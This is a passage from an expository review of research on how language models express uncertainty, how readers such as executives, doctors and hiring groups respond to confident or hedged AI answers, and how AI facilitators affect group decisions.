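The models put the words in the same order as people did, but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. Other gaps were much smaller, averaging about five points for "likely" and "unlikely". So if a model writes "unlikely" for a risk it estimates at 25%, a reader may take it to mean 20%. Petridis and colleagues suspected that the gap was larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the difference was only about two points and could be due to chance.

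In another test, a model received a number, gave a word for it, and then in a separate conversation gave a number for that word. On average, the final number was 4.5 points from the original for GPT-5.5, 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that always answered 50 would be off by about 25 points, and four smaller models, including GPT-5.4 nano, did worse than that. A company that uses a small, cheap model to fill in its risk register from written reports could get numbers that are almost unrelated to the original ones.

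These tests used single words with no context. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested something closer to report writing in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of one probability, such as the chance of a catastrophic flood next year. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. The simulations covered 100 combinations of likelihood and spread, in six settings ranging from cancer to restaurant recommendations.

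GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for its likelihood phrases. The score mainly measures whether the phrases express greater likelihood as the probability rises. In a separate check, GPT-5.4's phrases were also within about eight percentage points of expert values on average. Most of the other models, which were nearly all small, were off by 24 to 41 points.

GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on phrases for uncertainty, or 0.57 with another measure of spread. All the models defaulted to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", and giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help. But the test may be too harsh. With the settings Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used, even the most widely spread estimates had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points. Few people would call any of these predictions "completely uncertain", yet the score penalises a model for leaving phrases unused.

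### Whether a model's hedges match its own confidence

A model may define "likely" sensibly when asked and still use the word carelessly. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, looked at how models use such phrases in their answers. They collected human readings of 115 phrases from earlier research. They then had models answer test questions with these phrases, and calculated the value for each phrase that best predicted whether the answer was correct. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on science questions:

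| Phrase | Human reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The gaps are large, but the right-hand column doesn't show what GPT-4o "means" by each phrase. Taken literally, the zero would mean that GPT-4o was wrong every time it wrote "likely", which is hard to believe. The values were fitted on only 300 questions from each test set, so some phrases probably appeared just a few times. The results for whole sets of answers are more reliable. On school maths problems, the human readings did worse than chance at telling GPT-4o's correct answers from its wrong ones.

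A model might consistently use "probably" for the same level of confidence, even if that level isn't the one a person would expect. Readers could then learn what level the word indicates. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a statement, they asked the same question repeatedly and counted how many of the other answers didn't contradict the statement. They then averaged these estimates for each hedge.

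Hedges predicted confidence reasonably well within one type of task but less well across tasks. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on a different set. Different hedges also tended to go with similar levels of confidence. When Liu and Cohan left out statements with no hedge, the rank correlation of the hedges between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One small model kept its order, but for most, a reader can learn something from whether the model hedged at all and much less from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

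### Training a model to hedge faithfully

Retraining can improve the match between hedges and confidence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, introduced a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which works like this for short factual questions:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
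3. Look up the matching hedge in a table based on how people interpret such words. A share above 0.55 and up to 0.70 gets "likely".
4. Have another model work the hedge into the answer.
5. Retrain the original model on thousands of these hedged answers, so that it learns to add a suitable hedge without the repeated sampling.

Suppose the question is when a supplier was founded, and one of the answers is 1987. If six of the other nine answers are also 1987, the share is 6/9, or about 0.67, and the training example becomes "The supplier was likely founded in 1987."

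Eikema and colleagues scored how well a model's hedges matched its confidence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The open model OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 before the training and 0.78 after it. Just asking for hedges in the prompt raised the score only to 0.58. The training also lowered the model's accuracy by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on three sets of questions.

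A hedge that accurately reflects how consistently a model answers can still mislead, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will be trained to label it "certain". The retrained model also labeled about a third of its answers on the main test "impossible", because the table assigns that word when almost none of the model's other answers agree. Low agreement usually means that the model lacks the answer, but a reader told that a 1987 founding date is "impossible" will rule out a date that may be correct. The method has not yet been tested on forecasts or long reports.

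### One forecast and three managers

Suppose an assistant estimates a 65% chance that a supplier will deliver by 1 March and reports that delivery by then is "likely". That wording fits both ICD 203 and the table that Eikema and colleagues used. Three managers read the word as 60%, 70% and 80%, all within the range that Wark counted as agreement. As in the earlier supplier example, a late delivery would cost the company £100,000, but in this case the spare stock that would prevent the loss costs £30,000.

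| | Chance on time | Chance late | Expected loss without stock | Buy the stock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's forecast | 65% | 35% | £35,000 | Yes |
| First manager | 60% | 40% | £40,000 | Yes |
| Second manager | 70% | 30% | £30,000 | Makes no difference |
| Third manager | 80% | 20% | £20,000 | No |

The managers might argue about the stock without realising that they disagree about the forecast. The misreading can also spread. If the third manager writes 80% in a board paper, an editor who follows ICD 203 could fairly change it to "very likely", because 80% is on the border between two bands. The board would then read a more confident forecast, even though there was no new evidence about the supplier.

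### Printing the number beside the word

The obvious remedy is to put the number beside the word, as in "likely (about 65%)". Psychologists have tested something similar with sentences from the UN climate panel's reports, which use an official scale that gives each term a probability range. Readers interpreted the terms more closely in line with the scale when the range appeared beside the word than when they had to look it up in a separate table. These readers were members of the public rather than directors deciding on a budget, but the three managers face much the same problem.

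Printing the forecast itself is better than printing the range the word covers. If the managers read "likely (55–80%)", they would know what the word meant but not whether to buy the stock, because the break-even point is a 70% chance of on-time delivery, which lies inside that range.

Numbers may also help boards whose members work in different languages. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages how confident a model sounded in its hedged answers. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the weakest hedges as more confident than English speakers did, and Japanese speakers rated the strongest ones as less confident. Each language had its own set of phrases, which may explain part of the difference. But even within English, people gave a typical hedge a range about 23 percentage points wide.

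Numbers don't seem harder for models to learn than words. Eikema and colleagues trained a version of their model to produce a number instead of a hedge, and it scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.78 for words.

Without such training, the source of the number matters a great deal. Terranova and colleagues compared four signs of a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions, and the percentage the model stated for its own answer was the worst calibrated, behind even its hedges. A team should therefore print the numerical forecast that the word replaced, preferably from a system whose past forecasts have been scored, rather than ask the assistant afterwards how sure it is and print its reply.

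A number can also look more exact than it is. Ulmer and colleagues note that people read round figures such as 65 as approximate but assume a figure like 52 was measured, so "about 65%" is safer than "64.7%". Some readers struggle with percentages in any form, so there is good reason to keep the word alongside the number.

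## How individual readers respond to a confident AI answer

A manager who reads "likely (about 65%)" at least knows what the assistant estimated, but most AI answers give no figure, so readers have to judge from the wording how far to trust them. Many do this alone before a meeting and bring the resulting opinion with them.

### Executives, ChatGPT and one share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked "nearly 300" managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia one month ahead. That figure comes from the abstract of their Harvard Business Review article, which is a better authority than the "over 300" in a press report by Çelebi (2025), *AI made executives worse at stock picking*.

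Participants first looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent price and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the question with peers in small groups and others to consult ChatGPT. Those using ChatGPT were told not to speak to anyone. Everyone then made a revised forecast.

| | After ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the average forecast | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
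| Forecasts with decimals | More common | Less common |
| Accuracy, judged a month later | Worse than before | Better than before |

The researchers treated decimals in a forecast as a sign of overconfidence, because nobody can know next month's price to the cent. According to Çelebi, they suggested that ChatGPT may have extrapolated from the share's rise, and that its detailed answers seem to have impressed many executives. They also suggested that nobody wanted to look naive among peers, which may have moderated extreme forecasts. The experiment had only two groups, so the researchers couldn't test these explanations separately.

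The finding on accuracy is much weaker than it looks, because the same conversations could make either group's forecasts more accurate, depending on Nvidia's price at the end of the month. Suppose both groups began with an average forecast of $140 (an invented figure). If Nvidia ended the month at $130, the ChatGPT group's error would grow from $10 to $15.11, and the peer group's would shrink to $7.80. If it ended at $150, the ChatGPT group's error would shrink to $4.89, and the peer group's would grow to $12.20.

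Because all three hundred forecasts were of the same price, they are closer to one test of accuracy than to three hundred. The reported result suggests that Nvidia's price finished below most of the forecasts. If the price had jumped that month, the same experiment might have found that ChatGPT improves executives' predictions.

The shift in optimism doesn't depend on how Nvidia's shares later performed, and other research gives it some support. Chen and colleagues found that language models' own forecasts of share returns were too optimistic and relied too much on past trends. But the two groups of executives differed in more than their source of advice, because the ChatGPT group worked alone while the other group held a discussion. A third group that reconsidered alone, without ChatGPT, would have shown how much of the gap came from ChatGPT and how much from the lack of discussion.

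Decimals are also a rough measure of confidence, because someone who copies $142.37 from a chatbot may be no surer of it than someone who writes $142. Asking each executive for an 80% range before and after the consultation would have measured the change in confidence directly.

### Doctors with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with known answers. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

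Half the doctors had access to ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. The other half had access to a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). It was 18.3 points for the first-choice diagnosis alone.

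Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the damage in those three was probably about twice the average across all six, unless the errors also made doctors less likely to follow the good advice in the other cases.

The lower scores may just be the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also do worse, and that wouldn't be automation bias. The trial can't rule this out because the flawed advice always came from ChatGPT.

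To test whether the AI label itself did harm, another group of doctors could read exactly the same text, errors included, under the name of a human consultant. If they also lost 14 points, the label did no extra harm. If they lost 5, the other 9 would come from believing that an AI wrote the text. Teaching people to be more suspicious of AI would help if they trust it too much, but would do little about errors that mislead readers whoever wrote them.

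A group of doctors with no AI advice would also have helped separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice. The comparison group received six correct recommendations, so some of its lead may come from help that the other doctors didn't get in three cases. If unaided doctors scored 85%, the errors would account for the whole loss, but if they scored 73%, the flawed version of ChatGPT would have left doctors no worse off than having no assistant.

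Radiologists have shown a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

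Those suggestions were categories on a standard scale, so people can accept a machine's wrong suggestions even without persuasive prose. The review calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes the problem worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

### What makes an answer sound sure

Experiments outside medicine have tested the wording more directly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. Participants never saw those probabilities.

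The table shows how well each set of figures separated correct answers from wrong ones. The score is the one used earlier for forecasters' ranking ability, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | People who read its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

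The models had usable information about which answers were unreliable, but very little of it reached the reader. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

Participants also thought the models were right more often than they were, though this may not carry over to everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A person used to a more reliable assistant would naturally guess too high. The models are also old now. Participants' weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is harder to dismiss, because people who generally trust an assistant could still rate its doubtful answers as less likely to be right.

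In another experiment, the researchers varied the answer's opening ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). People's estimates fell with each step down in stated confidence, whichever model had written the text.

People had more confidence in GPT-3.5's answers when the explanations were long (a median of 115 words) than when they were short (a median of 34). The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their separation score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. A board member who asks for "more detail" on a doubtful claim may therefore become more convinced without learning anything about whether it's true.

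Other experiments found similar effects of explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of the answers right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's prediction. Adding the AI's explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, found that explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers that came with sources or a self-contradictory explanation.

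Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons, neither of which they tested, why models write confidently about answers even when their internal confidence is low. People prefer detailed explanations, so training on human preferences may reward them. Or a model that has already produced an answer may continue with the text that fits it best, much as people convince themselves of a choice after making it.

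### Readers' confidence in themselves

An AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to use details such as age, occupation and education to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 alongside an AI, and another 40 alone, and stated their confidence in each. The AI, a conventional statistical classifier rather than a language model, displayed an average confidence of about 80% and was right 80% of the time.

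In the middle stage, participants stated their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's view of each case. Their average confidence still moved towards the AI's during the stage, rising for some participants and falling for others. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision or decided while they watched.

For most participants, moving their confidence closer to the AI's made it a less accurate measure of their own ability. Participants were right about 64% of the time without help. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so any further step towards the AI's 80% made their calibration worse. Before the AI was introduced, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but afterwards there was no significant relation between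 accuracy and confidence. This is a problem for any team that gives more weight to its more confident members, although confidence was a weak guide to accuracy even before the AI was introduced.

The effect continued after participants stopped using the AI. Among those who never learned whether their predictions were correct, confidence was still closer to the AI's during the last 40 predictions than it had been at the start. Among those who got immediate feedback, confidence had moved back enough that the difference was no longer significant. Few boards get feedback after each decision, so they are probably more like the first group.

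However, nobody in the experiment completed all three stages without an AI, so people might have drifted in this direction anyway with practice. Every participant also worked with an AI of the same average confidence. A comparison with an AI that was only 60% confident would show whether it lowers people's confidence as well.

Language models also seem to make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer. With access to AI advice, they almost never declined, even though the advice was usually wrong, and they became much more confident and much less accurate. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people sought the advice less and declined to answer somewhat more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

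The loss of accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary assistants, since advice that is usually wrong will usually mislead people. The disappearance of "I don't know" is more worrying for a decision group, because that is sometimes the most useful thing a member can say. It is also surprising, because people normally give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view when moving halfway would serve them better. The researchers suggest that a fluent answer reduces how much people feel they need to know before responding.

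Using an assistant can also raise trust in it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people randomly assigned to receive AI advice became more confident in the AI, while the confidence of those who worked alone stayed more stable.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

If confident wording is part of the problem, the assistant could hedge. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested hedging with 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, four of them right and four wrong.

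For two of these groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, written in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonally for the other (such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like"). The rest of each answer was identical, so only the hedge could have caused the difference.

| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
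|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 4.30 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 4.27 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 4.34 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 4.22 |

People with the unhedged AI were about ten points less accurate than people with no AI, but just as confident. Only 19% of them said they had searched the internet, compared with 93% of those without AI.

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" recovered most of the lost accuracy. Impersonal hedges such as "there is uncertainty" led to a smaller improvement that was not statistically significant. It isn't clear why first-person hedges should work better. Perhaps impersonal hedges seem to be about medicine, whereas first-person ones are plainly about the answer.

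The researchers placed the hedges at random, so wrong answers were no more likely to be hedged than right ones. People in the first-person group were about as accurate when the AI's answer was unhedged (73.6%) as when it was hedged (75.7%). Seeing some hedges seems to have made them more careful about all the answers.

There is little sign here of under-reliance, which is when people reject correct answers. A general increase in caution can cause it. The AI was right on exactly half the questions, so the averages in the table allow a rough calculation. First-person hedges cut agreement with wrong answers from about 67% to 52%, while agreement with right answers stayed above 90%. Participants could check the answers, and checking tends to confirm correct ones.

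### When hedging costs more than it saves

When an assistant is wrong half the time, caution about its answers can appear to do little harm. Suppose hedges lead a reader to reject 10 more of every 100 correct answers and 20 more of every 100 wrong ones. All the questions are yes-or-no, so a reader who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

| Out of 100 answers | Correct answers lost | Errors avoided | Net effect |
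|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right 50% of the time | 5 | 10 | 5 more right |
| Assistant right 90% of the time | 9 | 2 | 7 fewer right |

A reader who reacts to the hedges in the same way does better with the poor assistant and worse with the good one. A company that hedges all its assistant's answers could easily end up in the bottom row. It might still accept that result if an uncaught error does far more harm than a missed correct answer.

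People also reject good advice that contains no hedges. Researchers told participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but the participants reached only 49.8% accuracy with it. The surer they were beforehand, the less often they switched to a conflicting answer from the AI. Similarly, when Li and colleagues had an AI act as an adviser, participants whose confidence poorly matched their accuracy rejected more of its correct predictions, probably because most of them overrated themselves. A confident AI can therefore cause under-reliance by making users too sure of their own judgment.

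In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of showing the model's own confidence instead of adding hedges at random. The study used 192 people and another set of eight medical questions. The AI, GPT-4o mini, was again right on half.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
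| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step of the argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on each uncertain word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. With a single score, people accepted fewer of the correct answers, but the difference could be due to chance. Shading individual words significantly increased agreement overall. Scores for each step led people to check less, reducing the estimated chance that someone clicked a link for a given question from 56% to 32%. One participant in that group didn't verify anything because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

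The uncertainty scores were probably inaccurate. Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's stated confidence or the probabilities of its words, and deliberately kept cases where the model was confident and wrong, since current models often are. Their results therefore show the effect of showing people typical uncertainty scores, and accurate scores might work better.

Steyvers and colleagues provide some evidence that people judge the reliability of an AI's answers considerably better when the wording matches the model's internal confidence. They picked out responses where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. With these responses, people still didn't answer more questions correctly themselves. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but had no better one to offer. An accurate hedge is more useful to a purchasing manager,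 who can phone the supplier to check.

### General warnings and specific ones

Most assistants display a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who saw warnings about the risks of using AI for health information trusted it less than people who saw none, but they were about as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on it. A warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help readers decide which answers to check.

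A follow-up to the trial with planted errors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested attaching a warning to each answer. Seventy-two doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

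The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show how much the traffic light contributed. Three models from different families produced the ratings, and they had to recognise errors that the researchers had planted. ChatGPT's natural mistakes may be harder for them to spot, because models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes and rate them green.

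## Group discussions with an AI facilitator

A manager who consults an assistant alone has nobody to point out what its answer leaves out. A group can do better because its members have different information, but they often leave much of it unsaid. Several research teams have therefore added a language model to a group's chat as a facilitator that manages the discussion and leaves the decision to the members.

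### Hidden profiles

Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which group members have to pool what they know to find the right choice. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three chose among three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and citations. The right choice was the candidate rated exceptional on the most attributes. All three members saw the same four attributes, and each also saw two that the others did not.

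| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the four public attributes) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The whole group, if it shares everything | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts with a different favourite, and the public attributes alone favour C. Member 3 has good reason to switch to A after hearing Member 1's two private facts in A's favour. Member 2 needs to hear those two facts and another from Member 3 before A overtakes B.

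Groups tend to talk about what everybody already knows, partly because more people can bring it up. Suppose each member of a three-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all three know has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) describes other reasons groups fail to use information that only some members have. People prefer to share facts that support the option they already like. Some members contribute little, either because they leave the work to others or because speaking up makes them nervous, so whatever only they know stays out of the discussion. Groups also settle on an early favourite before properly considering the alternatives. Even when someone shares a fact that only they know, the group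 may give it less weight because nobody else can confirm it.

### The facilitator in the hiring experiment

Córdova and colleagues randomly assigned 138 groups (414 people) to three conditions of 46 groups each. In the first, groups had no facilitator. In the second, each member had a private AI facilitator whose messages nobody else could see. In the third, one shared facilitator wrote to the whole group.

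The software checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, a model called the evaluator (GPT-5) scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment:

| Intervention | What raises its score | What the message does | Members who saw it (private / shared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The group is discussing several topics at once, or somebody asks what it has covered | Lists and counts each candidate's ratings so far | 98% / 100% |
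| Nudge | A member has gone quiet or has named no specific attribute | Invites that member to contribute | 22% / 59% |
| Devil's advocate | Members agree quickly and nobody objects | Names the current favourite and argues for a rival | 56% / 76% |

If the highest score was above 70, a second step, the generator (also GPT-5), wrote the message in fewer than 75 words. Otherwise, the chat continued without an intervention. For example, if the scores were 60 for a summary, 40 for a nudge and 85 for a devil's advocate, the group would get an argument for another candidate. The scoring guide put "moderate need" at 60 to 70, so the facilitator intervened only when the evaluator rated the need as strong. If somebody posted while the model was working, the software discarded the draft and started again.

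The facilitator didn't know the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best, but it had two advantages that an assistant in a real meeting would probably lack. The prompt for the shared facilitator listed which member had information about which attributes, so it could ask the right person about teaching. The summaries also counted exceptional ratings, which was the rule for finding the best candidate. A hiring committee rarely has a rule like this, and its members may not know who has the missing facts.

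### More correct decisions

Without a facilitator, 15 of the 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for A, the correct choice. With private AI facilitators, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, and the result was the same with a shared one. Groups with either kind of facilitator were therefore about 1.7 times as likely to reach a correct unanimous decision, with an odds ratio of about 2.69 (95% interval 1.15 to 6.28).

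This is a large gain, but the interval is wide, so its size is quite uncertain. It's less clear how the facilitators produced it. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about A, compared with 1.7 in groups with no facilitator. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, and the difference from 1.7 could easily be due to chance.

Córdova and colleagues found that groups with private facilitators repeated public facts, which everybody knew, about half as often as groups without AI, after adjusting for the number of messages and of different facts in each discussion. The reduction with a shared facilitator was smaller and not statistically significant.

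The strongest effect was on messages of agreement, such as "I can agree with A too". Groups sent 57% more of them with private facilitators and 59% more with a shared one, after adjusting for how much they talked. Groups with a shared facilitator also sent 54% more messages about how to reach a decision.

All three interventions ran together, so the experiment can't show whether the summaries, the nudges or the devil's advocate had the largest effect. Nearly everyone saw a summary, so it is at least plausible that the summaries did.

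### Unanimous and wrong

Córdova and colleagues did not set out to measure how well groups hold uncertainty, but their results contain some evidence.

The odds of a unanimous vote, right or wrong, were 4.11 times as high with private facilitators as without AI, and 4.75 times as high with a shared facilitator. The paper doesn't report how many groups were unanimous, but with 46 groups in each condition, only one set of counts fits both odds ratios and their confidence intervals: 23 without AI, 37 with private facilitators and 38 with a shared one. Subtracting the correct groups from these counts gives the number that were unanimous and wrong.

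| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous votes that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Unanimous votes were about as reliable with AI as without it. If they had been correct 65% of the time, as they were without AI, the increase in unanimous votes alone would have produced 24 or 25 correct groups, close to the 26 in each AI condition. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy therefore came with the increase in unanimous votes.

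With AI, 14 or 15 more groups were unanimous and 11 more chose the best candidate. Roughly three quarters of the additional unanimous votes were therefore correct, compared with the one third expected from random guessing.

But the groups that failed with AI were less often split. Without AI, 31 groups failed to agree on A, and 23 of those (74%) had a split vote. With AI, 20 groups failed in each condition, and only 9 (45%) and 8 (40%) of them were split. In the other groups, everyone agreed on the wrong person. A chair who treats a split vote as a reason to look again would therefore have reviewed a smaller share of the failures with AI. These percentages rest on few groups, and the increase in wrong unanimous votes, from 8 to 11 or 12, could be chance.

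The scoring also favours agreement. A group with two votes for A and one for B counts as a failure, although a committee deciding by majority would have hired A, the best candidate. The paper doesn't report majority votes. If many of the 23 split groups without AI had a majority for A, the benefit for such a committee would be smaller than 24 percentage points.

The payment scheme also gave a member no financial reason to dissent once the other two agreed. Each member earned a bonus of $1.50, on top of a base payment of $2.80, if the whole group voted for the best candidate. Suppose two members are going to vote for B and the third prefers A. The third member can earn the bonus only by voting for B, because a vote for A would break unanimity even if A were the best candidate.

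The bonus was the same in all three conditions, so it can't explain the difference between them on its own. But it rewarded members for dropping their doubts, so a facilitator that made it easier to settle on one name was helping them do what they were paid to do. A board, by contrast, would usually want a doubtful director to vote against the proposal, or at least have the doubt recorded in the minutes.

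Even when all the facts were shared, A led only narrowly, with four exceptional ratings to the other two candidates' three each. The task's rules made this lead decisive. In a real appointment the choice would be close, and it could change if one referee had been generous or if the department cared more about funding than mentoring. The best record of such a decision would be something like "A, narrowly", but a unanimous vote doesn't show how small the lead was.

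### Agreement with little evidence

Córdova and colleagues also calculated how many members had good grounds for choosing A by the end of each discussion. For each member, they counted the exceptional ratings on that member's own sheet and any that someone had mentioned in the chat, then checked whether A was strictly ahead.

All three members had evidence that favoured A in 15 groups without AI, 19 with a shared facilitator and only 12 with private ones. Better-informed members therefore can't explain the success of the groups with private facilitators. In 15 of the 26 correct groups with private facilitators, at most one member had evidence that favoured A, compared with 10 of the 26 correct groups with a shared facilitator and 6 of the 15 without AI.

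Córdova and colleagues suggest that private facilitators may have helped groups act correctly on limited knowledge, for instance by repeating facts that went against a member's first preference. Or members may have deferred to whoever sounded best informed. Someone who reads "I chose candidate A, exceptional in 3 areas" learns the conclusion but not the facts behind it, and the count of visible ratings would not include those three. This would be uncertainty absorption on a small scale. It worked well here because Member 1 happened to hold the best evidence, but the other two members had no way to check that.

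Incomplete sharing can also hide the right answer from the one person whose initial evidence favoured it. Member 1's sheet favoured A by three ratings to two. If Member 3 mentions C's private exceptional rating but forgets A's, Member 1 sees a tie. In 19 of the 138 groups, nobody had evidence favouring A by the end, so the discussion must have removed A's lead in Member 1's evidence.

### More facts, same decision

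Alsobay and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a much less encouraging result. They gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message at the start encouraging them to share everything they knew, and the rest had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o. The model posted a message every 90 seconds, inviting people to contribute and keeping a list of pros and cons.

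Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. They also mentioned more than groups with the opening message or the human facilitator. The AI seems to have drawn out quiet members in particular. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of its groups, compared with 39% of groups without help.

None of this improved the choice. Groups chose the best city 31% of the time without help, 21% with the opening message, 30% with a human facilitator and 23% with the AI. These differences could be due to chance. The rough 95% interval for the AI's effect runs from 23 percentage points worse than no help to 6 points better, which leaves room for a small benefit but rules out a gain as large as the 24 points in the hiring experiment.

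Many groups discussed enough evidence to identify the best city but didn't choose it. If the groups with the AI facilitator had chosen by counting the positive and negative facts that came up in their own discussions, 63% would have picked the best city, compared with the 23% that did. Facts about Myloria, the city everyone had preferred at the start, were more strongly related to the final choice than facts about the best city.

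The two experiments differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain the results:

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Three strangers in a text chat | Five strangers in a text chat |
| First preferences | Each member's facts favoured a different candidate, and one favoured the best | Every member's facts favoured the same wrong city |
| Finding the best option | Count the exceptional ratings | Judge descriptions such as "friendly and welcoming residents" |
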